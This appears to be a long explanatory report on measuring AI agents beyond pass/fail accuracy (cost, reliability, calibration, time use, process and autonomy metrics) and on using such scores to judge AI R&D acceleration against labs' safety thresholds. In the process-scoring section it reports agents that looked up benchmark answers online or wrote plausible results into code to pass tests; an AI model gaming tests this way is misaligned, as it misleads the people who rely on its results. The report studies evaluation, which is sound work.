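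Most general-purpose tasks don't produce a number that could be used for a graded score. Dong and colleagues found such a number in the tests for 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, but in none of the tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. Where it exists, the number can show differences that pass/fail scoring misses. They reran 13 of the Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, three of which tied on pass/fail scoring. On one task, those three passed every time, but Claude Opus 5's median solution was 10.9 times as fast as the baseline, while the other two models' solutions were only 1.3 times as fast.

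GAIA has no such number to recover, because each answer is marked right or wrong. At the leading score of 93.36% on 300 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points. If two agents' errors were independent, their scores would have to differ by about 4 points for the difference to be statistically significant, and the leader is less than 7 points from a perfect score.

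## What can be measured besides whether the task was done?

Two agents that both answer 93% of GAIA's questions correctly may differ in how much they cost, how reliably they repeat a success and how much human help they need. Agency metrics measure how an agent works rather than whether it finished the task. Published agency metrics cover these three differences, as well as use of time and quality of the process.

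These measures can reveal differences between agents when accuracy no longer does. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of research papers by running the papers' code. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 (at its high reasoning setting) both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.

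### Cost and the cost-accuracy frontier

The usual measure of cost is what the model's provider charges for a run. Providers charge by the token and give a discount on input they have stored, or cached, from an earlier call:

cost = new input × input price + cache reads × read price + cache writes × write price + output × output price

The Princeton group's *GAIA Benchmark* page lists this cost for each evaluation. These are the five on its cost-accuracy frontier, all in the group's own harness:

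| Model (reasoning setting) | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% | $5 |
| o4-mini (high) | 54.5% | $59 |
| o4-mini (low) | 58.2% | $73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high) | 64.2% | $122 |
| Claude Opus 4 (high) | 64.8% | $666 |

An agent is on the frontier if no cheaper option is at least as accurate. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also counts mixtures of agents as options, because a user can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another. Splitting the questions evenly between o4-mini (low) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would cost about $98 and get about 61% right, so a $98 agent with 60% accuracy would not be on the frontier.

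Claude Opus 4 answered 11 more questions correctly than o4-mini (low) for an extra $593, or about $54 per additional correct answer. It answered only one more correctly than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for an extra $543. The most expensive model reached the frontier on only one of the paper's nine benchmarks.

Newer models have moved the frontier. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* home page lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 74.5% on GAIA for $178, making it cheaper and more accurate than Claude Opus 4. The group has since stopped adding new models so that it can work on reliability. Arena (2026) gives a frontier for August 2026 based on people's real sessions with agents. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at +12.19% and $1.78 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored +7.73% at $0.74. These scores reflect signals such as task completion and how well the agent follows corrections, so they aren't comparable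 with GAIA accuracy.

Many steps along a frontier may be due to luck. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, reanalyzed the Princeton group's records and found that 27 of 35 steps on seven benchmarks were not statistically significant, including seven of nine on GAIA. Suppose two agents get different results on m tasks, and the same agent wins all m. If the agents were equally good, the chance of a result this one-sided would be

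p = 2 × (1/2)^m

With five such tasks, p is 0.063, and with six it is 0.031. So the smallest gap that can be significant at the usual 5% level is six questions, or 3.6 points on GAIA's 165 public questions. In practice each agent solves some tasks that the other fails, and Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that the test would need a true gap of 13.3 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The gap between o4-mini (low) and Claude Opus 4 is well below that, at 6.7 points. The test is therefore too small to justify the higher price, though it doesn't show that the two are equally good.

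Published costs can also be wrong. For one run on a small version of SWE-bench, the published cost was $489, but Srinivasan and Menzies calculated $42 from the token records. The software appears to have counted cached tokens twice. Prices change too, so some older runs of OpenAI's o3 look five times as expensive as they would be at its later price.

In ML engineering, model calls are only part of an agent's cost, because the agent also uses hardware to train models. *Diversity over Scale* reports the cost of model calls for agents that worked on the MLE-bench Lite competitions without a GPU. Qwen 3.5 122B won medals in 27.3% of the competitions at $1.90 per competition, and the much smaller Granite 4.2 8B won medals in 13.6% at $0.25. Each medal therefore cost about $7 for Qwen and $1.80 for Granite. Cost per medal favors an agent that wins only the easiest medals, whereas a frontier of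 cost and medal rate would show that Qwen won twice as many.

Hardware can affect the result as much as the choice of model. *ScienceFlow* estimates that its medal rate on the full MLE-bench would fall from 70.2% to 63.6% if no task could use more than one GPU. A useful cost figure for ML engineering would include the price of GPU hours as well as tokens.

### Reliability

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. This is pass@3, the kind of measure used with MLE-bench. Its chance of succeeding all three times is 0.7³, or about 34%. This is pass^3, the kind used with τ-bench. Pass@3 is more useful to someone who can test three results and keep the best one, while pass^3 is more useful to an airline whose customers each get one attempt.

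Another agent might solve the same seven tasks out of ten every time and always fail the other three. Its average is also 70%, but its pass@3 and pass^3 both equal that average. This agent is easier to work with because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with a score called outcome consistency:

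outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task that an agent always solves or always fails contributes 1, and a task it solves half the time contributes 0. The agent that always solves the same seven tasks scores 1. The one with a 70% chance on every task would score 0.16 over a very large number of attempts, but about 0.33 on average with five attempts per task, because small samples tend to look more one-sided than the true success rate.

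Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each of GAIA's public questions and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

The *Benchmark* page for GAIA on Princeton University's reliability dashboard shows that agents with very different accuracy can be equally consistent. The most accurate agent got 79.2% right and the least accurate got 12.9%. Both had an outcome consistency of 0.84, which the weaker agent reached by reliably failing.

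Calibration is the match between an agent's confidence and its success rate. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent after each task how confident it is, then group the tasks by stated confidence. They average the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups and subtract the result from 1. If an agent is 80% confident on every task and succeeds on 60%, its calibration is 0.8. Recent models, especially Claude models, are better calibrated than older ones.

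An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that the agent reported higher confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and the most accurate agent on the GAIA dashboard scored only 0.57.

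Other studies also found that agents' confidence was a poor guide to whether they would succeed. In Nadgir and colleagues' repeated runs on CORE-Bench, agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but that number was unrelated to whether they eventually succeeded. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of predicting whether GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 would succeed on τ²-bench, two based on token probabilities and one on stated confidence. The discrimination scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.69.

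The third part of reliability is robustness, the share of an agent's accuracy that survives a change in conditions:

robustness = min(accuracy after the change / original accuracy, 1)

Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data the tools returned, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most agents coped well with the failures and the new formats, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded. The agent with the best overall reliability on the GAIA dashboard scored 0.77 for rewording, which means its accuracy would fall from 68.5% to about 53% with reworded instructions.

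Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the 70% example shows. More capable agents are also not always more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. They used only one harness per benchmark, so some of the inconsistency may come from the harness. Of the five agents that Nadgir and colleagues ran repeatedly, the more accurate were also more consistent, but those agents were already close to 100% accuracy, which leaves little room for inconsistency.

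Most of these measures would work for ML engineering. Developers who run MLE-bench three times, as its designers recommend, could report pass^3 without further runs. Calibration is even easier to measure, because an agent's validation score already predicts its test score, and the gap between the two shows how far the agent misjudged its model. Chan and colleagues in effect tested robustness when they disguised the competition descriptions, and GPT-4o kept 99% of its medal rate. The obstacle is compute, since five repeats and five rewordings would mean ten passes through MLE-bench, or up to 18,000 GPU hours.

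### Use of time

A user who has a GPU for six hours needs an agent that can plan its work to fit that time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests whether agents can work for a requested time, predict how long a task will take, and estimate afterward how long it took. Its 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks, and the requested times range from about a minute to 60 hours.

For the first part, each agent attempted each task three times with a different requested time. A run counts as on time if it ends within 5% of the request. The typical deviation is the average factor by which an agent misses, so taking either 5 or 20 minutes when asked for 10 is a deviation of 2:

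| Agent | Runs on time | Typical deviation | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86× | 1.9× |

Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of what the user requested. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran Fable 5.1 in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on a smaller set of tasks, most of the difference between the two models remained.

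An agent can stop on time without having used the time well. In 158 Astra runs whose transcripts could be classified, the agent explicitly slept in 14 after it seemed to have finished, and rechecked earlier work in 74. On nearly two-thirds of the tasks, the score was the same for the longest requested working time as for the shortest, which was typically a sixteenth as long. But stopping early sometimes lowered the score. On one OSWorld task, Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

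Astra and Sol were much worse at predicting how long a task would take than at working for a requested time, while Fable 5.1 was about equally poor at both. When no time was set, most forecasts from the three agents were too high, and the typical error was a factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. Afterward, the agents could estimate the time accurately from clues in their transcripts, such as timestamps. Without those clues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38. So the agents seem to track time by reading clocks and logs, and a harness that hides these could make them much worse at managing a deadline.

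AgentTime includes some machine-learning research, such as two tasks from PostTrainBench with requests to work for up to 30 hours. Fable 5.1 followed time requests much better on open-ended work like this, where there is always something left to improve. The measured trend implies that asking it to work 16 times as long would make it work about 8.5 times as long on the open-ended benchmarks, but only 1.6 times as long on the others. Its poor overall result may therefore understate how well it would use a day on MLE-bench. However, only four of the 222 tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, and each agent had one run per request.

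MLE-bench runs can also be measured by how long an agent takes to produce its first medal-winning solution. The grader can calculate this afterward from saved submissions without telling the agent its score. *ScienceFlow* uses this measure to show what parts of its harness contribute. In the toxic-comments competition, the median time to a first medal was 2.1 hours with the component that lets the agent return to an earlier saved state, and 5.2 hours without it. Across the Lite tasks, the share of runs with a medal rose only from 77.3% after 12 hours to 80.3% after 24.

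### Scoring the process

There are two main ways to score how an agent worked. Milestone scoring gives credit for reaching particular points on the way to the goal. A simple version is

score = sum over milestones of (weight × 1 if reached, 0 if not)

In the earlier machine-parts example, the milestones might be splitting the data before copying any records, training a model that runs, saving predictions in the right format, and beating a simple baseline on new parts. The agent that copied records before splitting the data would miss the first milestone, even though its program ran and its reported accuracy was high. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, similarly gives partial credit by averaging over several aspects of a task.

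Milestones show where an agent got stuck, and a program can often check them. But benchmark designers have to decide in advance what a good route looks like and how much each step is worth, so an agent that finds a better route may lose credit. MLE-bench reports some milestones, such as producing a valid file and beating the median human, but these describe only the agent's submission, not whether its method was sound.

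The alternative is trajectory scoring, which examines the transcript of the run. Transcripts are usually too long for people to read in large numbers, so researchers give a language model a list of behaviors to look for. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* did this with 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks and checked a sample of the flagged behaviors by hand. Some agents had found a benchmark's answers online, and others had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Depending on the benchmark, agents were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed in runs where they took steps to verify their results. Verification may not have caused the success, since agents may only get as far as checking on easier tasks.

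Nadgir and colleagues have better evidence about a habit that matters in ML engineering, debugging research code that fails to run instead of rewriting it. Agents that found the cause and fixed it succeeded 95.2% of the time, while agents that gave up and rewrote the code succeeded 67.8% of the time. The gap was about the same (96% to 68%) on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, so it isn't just due to agents rewriting code on harder tasks.

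The model that reads the transcripts is the weak point, because it finds only the behaviors on its list. It can also raise false alarms, as happened with o1-preview's medal-winning submissions on MLE-bench, or miss failures, as when a model judge passed failed runs on Gaia2. Checking a judge requires transcripts in which people have labeled the individual steps, and Oh and colleagues found that benchmarks with such labels are scarce. It is safer to let a program check whatever it can, such as whether an agent's code opened the test file, and to have people confirm the model's flags.

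### Independence from human help

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without its user's involvement, and capability as how well it does on benchmarks. An agent could be very capable and still need someone to approve every step. Testini and colleagues argue that evaluations should therefore consider the amount of human work as well as the quality of the result.

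The simplest measures count interventions. *HAS-Bench* reports the share of all steps that people took, and *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a rate for chemistry agents:

mandatory human-intervention rate = decisions that require human approval / all consequential decisions

If five of 20 consequential decisions in an experiment need a person's approval, the rate is 0.25. It may reflect the laboratory's rules more than the agent's ability, since a cautious laboratory could require approval for decisions the agent always gets right.

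An evaluation can also measure how task completion depends on human help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a security paper, defines TCR@k as the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k human interventions. Suppose an agent completes four of ten tasks alone, three more with one intervention each, and another with three interventions. Its TCR@0 is 40%, its TCR@1 is 70% and its TCR@3 is 80%. Plotting these values shows how much the share of completed tasks rises with each additional intervention allowed. The "assisted evaluation" in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) instead sets a success rate and looks for the least help an agent needs to reach it.

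Most of these are proposals, but Nadgir and colleagues measured independence in an experiment. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work after a person started it. In the other six, the researcher's help ranged from a small suggestion to a complete change of direction. Sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long, and five of those 25 reached the three-hour limit, so the true speed-up is probably larger. But the papers were the only answer key, so the study shows that the agent could finish alone, not how often it was right.

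Every agent in MLE-bench works without help, so the benchmark can't measure differences in independence, and its medal rate is in effect a TCR@0. A version that let agents ask an engineer a limited number of questions would show whether an agent that wins no medal alone needs one hint or constant supervision. It would also have to grade agents' decisions about when to ask, since an agent that never asks looks independent even when it should have asked. *HAS-Bench* includes a measure of this kind, which penalizes agents that request approval for trivial actions.

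### When only the result matters

A company that wants a good prediction model doesn't need to care whether the agent worked tidily or slept for an hour, as long as someone can easily check the result before using it and a failed attempt does no harm. If the company has plenty of labeled data, it can run an agent eight times, test all eight models and keep the best. It then needs a high pass@8 at a reasonable cost, and inconsistency may even help if it leads the agent to try different methods. Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency is undesirable in a brainstorming tool.

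The objection applies mainly to process scores. Cost and reliability are facts about results, since they measure how much a result costs and how often the agent can repeat it. A careful transcript is only indirect evidence that the result is good, and it adds little if a grader can measure the result directly.

But the final result can hide harm done along the way. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* points out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. The objection also fails when nobody checks the agent's work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant for someone who reviews its work, but Rabanser and colleagues consider it unacceptable for running a process alone.

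Whether an ML engineering agent's work can be judged by its results alone depends on whether the grader has the correct labels. MLE-bench's grader has them, so it can measure the quality of a model however the agent built it. A manufacturer that wants to predict next year's failures doesn't have next year's labels. It has to rely on the agent's own validation score, so somebody has to check how the agent split the data.

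## What are these scores used to decide?

AI companies test agents on ML engineering because an agent that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors, which could speed it up further. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains that it could bring both AI's benefits and its dangerous abilities sooner. Safety research might fall behind, because safety is harder to measure than capability.

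The leading companies' safety policies therefore include thresholds for this ability, and Chan and colleagues built MLE-bench with those policies in mind. They suggested using it to measure model autonomy for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, autonomous capabilities for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and ML research and development for Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

The threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy has two parts, according to a blog post by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but gives her own opinions (Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). First, Anthropic must observe or expect that its models are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. Second, AI's contribution, rather than growth in computing power, must plausibly be the cause. A medal rate can't show whether either part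 is met, because it measures what an agent can do on fixed tasks at one moment.

### What replaced the test scores

A system card is a long model card that also covers a new model's risks. A post in wunan's thread on the forum LessWrong describes an Anthropic system card in which all the tests of AI research were close to saturation. The card also gave heavy users' estimates of how much the model sped up their work, with a median of 2x and a mean of over 3x. The post's writer doubted these estimates because an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

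A saturated test can't show that a model falls short of a threshold, so Anthropic needed other evidence for its February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company used internal AI research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. In its original review, METR judged this evidence inadequate. The survey had too few participants and response options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In the report, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

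METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key areas. These results supported the decision better than a survey did.

Setting an upper limit on a model's abilities became harder as models grew stronger. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some from research and development. The model solved several that no public model had solved in earlier evaluations, and METR couldn't set an upper limit on its abilities with these tasks. On a separate open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

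By September, test results were only part of the evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. It added a few tests of its own, such as Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Three weeks later, METR asked whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Tests of the finished model can help answer the first question but provide little evidence about the second.

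System cards now include estimates of acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times from a card for a Haiku model. Test scores are a poor basis for such estimates unless they stay comparable from one model to the next. Dong and colleagues found that only a third of the agent results in companies' model cards could be compared with those for the previous flagship.

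### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first of METR's two November reports, is based on far more than public scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and conducting about 15 interviews.

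Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

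Other reasonable ways of analyzing the index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the reasoning about causes because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster.

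The doubling matters because it is so close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic publicly reported a speed-up, but "not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version of its report. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

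In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. In its amended S-1 of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### How much faster are the researchers?

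Cotra argues that if progress doubles, AI must be speeding up the researchers by more than a factor of two, because better software is only one source of progress, along with more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute half. If the contribution from computing power stays the same, software has to contribute three times as much as before to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).

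Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labor and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of software progress ∝ √(research labor × experiment compute)

Tripling the rate with the same experiment compute would take nine times as much labor. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times, which she raises to roughly 10 because new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

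Because of the squaring, the result of this calculation depends heavily on the starting estimate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's estimate with all developers, software has to contribute 1.8 times as much and labor has to rise only 3.2-fold (1.8²), before any allowance for harder ideas. The agreement with the staff's figure is also weak support, because METR criticized the February survey. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research had similar doubts about a later survey and asked what the question was and how long people had spent answering it.

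Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all of Kwa's models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

These figures are easy to confuse because they all describe a speed-up, but of different things:

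| Source | What became faster | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | Progress on a benchmark index | 1.9× |
| METR, all developers' models | Progress on a benchmark index | 1.4× |
| METR's pilot experiment | One optimization task, with Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6 | 1.8× |
| Kwa | Researchers' output, from coding agents alone | More than 2× |
| Cotra | Research labor needed to double progress | About 10× |

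### The time horizon

METR is best known for the time horizon, a way of expressing an agent's ability as a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and their typical time on successful attempts becomes its length. Agents then make six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from length. One way to write this curve is

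P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the agent has a 20% chance of succeeding at a 16-hour task and an 80% chance at a one-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, so an agent with a four-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for four hours. A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

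Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. Some are from RE-Bench, so the horizon is partly an ML engineering score in different units. The people who set the times were new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would usually be faster.

The time horizon has no maximum, unlike a medal rate, but METR still needs tasks long enough to measure it. The suite it introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more by METR's count. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

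The second November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), compared with eightfold at the earlier plot's doubling time of about four months.

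METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

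Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't represent equal improvements. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time could stay constant even if the rate at which models improve changed.

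### Tasks that need judgment

Kinniment and colleagues also tested abilities that automatic grading tends to miss. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. This is close to real AI research because the model has to decide what is worth measuring and whether the measurement would convince others.

METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar." A count of useful designs would not have shown that improvement. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

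These results fit the shadow evaluation described earlier, in which an agent ran hundreds of experiments but misinterpreted them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. A few researchers' opinions about a few designs are not enough to estimate anything as precise as a doubling time of 3.6 months.

METR similarly considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on the language-model training task and information from Anthropic. But it still thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

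### Different readings from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also believes that agents are speeding up its research. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI cautioned that overall research progress probably wouldn't grow as fast as its measures of agent use, because research has many other bottlenecks.

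A follow-up in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, covers research inputs (agent use and its cost relative to human labor), how researchers spend their time, and outputs, including code, experiments and a capability index. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far less than a work week.

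Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data undermine forecasts based on METR's chart. He estimates that the best models in early September would have an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when he compares the same models on both scales.

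Naam is right that the two kinds of task shouldn't be treated as equivalent, and METR warns that real work is messier than its tasks. But if some real requests are impossible, the 80% standard makes the gap look larger. Naam discusses this objection too. If 15% of requests can't be done, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall (0.80/0.85). If 21% can't be done, no agent can reach 80% at any task length.

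Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), an article on the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

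Anthropic and Google DeepMind could both be right, since they may use AI differently and have different models. AI could be contributing even if the index is steady, because it could be making up for ideas getting harder to find. Naam also considers the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead.

### What a benchmark score could have told them

A low score on an ML engineering benchmark can support a decision better than a high one. In 2024, the best agent won medals on about 17% of its attempts at MLE-bench. An agent that usually fails at well-defined competitions is unlikely to be able to run frontier research by itself, so that score was fairly good evidence that full automation of such research was some way off. Medal rates above 70% don't support the conclusion that it is now close, because the competitions leave out choosing the problem, inventing a method and judging the results.

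For example, suppose a decision-maker thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dramatically accelerating a company's research. Suppose also that agents have a 95% chance of beating the human reference on some benchmark if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Beating the reference would raise that estimate only to about 12% (0.095/0.815), while falling short would lower it to about 3% (0.005/0.185).

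Forecasters reasoned in much the same way in a pilot study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) agreed that they would learn little from agents beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many already expected agents to saturate the benchmark by 2027. They would learn more from results on month-long, open-ended research projects. If AI outperformed human researchers on those, the median expert would put the probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress at 20.5%, and the median superforecaster would put it at 18%.

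Benchmarks can help with the first part of Anthropic's threshold, the speed of progress, if the scores are comparable over several years. The medal rate is badly suited to this because developers have changed the hardware and time limits, and because it can't exceed 100%, so its growth must slow even if agents keep improving. An index that adds harder benchmarks avoids that ceiling but may still overstate general progress. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration, the three measures that showed it were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of the top two models in Epoch's index met the standard for its employees.

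No benchmark could have settled the second part, whether AI was the cause, because an agent's score would be the same whether people or earlier agents had made the improvements behind it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend that companies also track how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, how the company uses its computing power, and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of staff. They also suggest randomized experiments that compare work done with and without AI. METR's pilot was a step in this direction, but it compared two AI models and had no group working without AI.

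## Should the two kinds be combined, and how?

It is useful to publish ML engineering and general-purpose results side by side for the same agent, but averaging them into one number hides much of what the extra results add. The argument for combining technical tests with agency metrics has four premises:

1. Real work needs both technical skill and good agency, such as reliability and sensible use of time.
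2. Neither kind of benchmark measures both.
3. The two vary independently enough that measuring both adds information.
4. People make better decisions when they see both results.

Whether real work needs both kinds of ability depends on the job. A manufacturer that wants to predict which parts will fail needs an agent that splits the data correctly, and probably one that meets a deadline and reports its mistakes. But the manufacturer can tolerate an unreliable agent if it can test several models and keep the best.

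It is mostly true that neither kind of benchmark measures both technical skill and agency, since there is no ability that MLE-bench and Gaia2 both test fully. But technical tests can include agency metrics without a general-purpose benchmark. For example, repeated MLE-bench runs can show that an agent is reliable, which a high GAIA score doesn't. A general-purpose benchmark is necessary only for abilities that ML engineering tasks don't use, such as searching the web or dealing with customers.

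The premise about independence is the one that existing data can test best.

### How closely do benchmark scores move together?

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks that shared at least five models. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so rankings were only slightly less similar across categories than within them.

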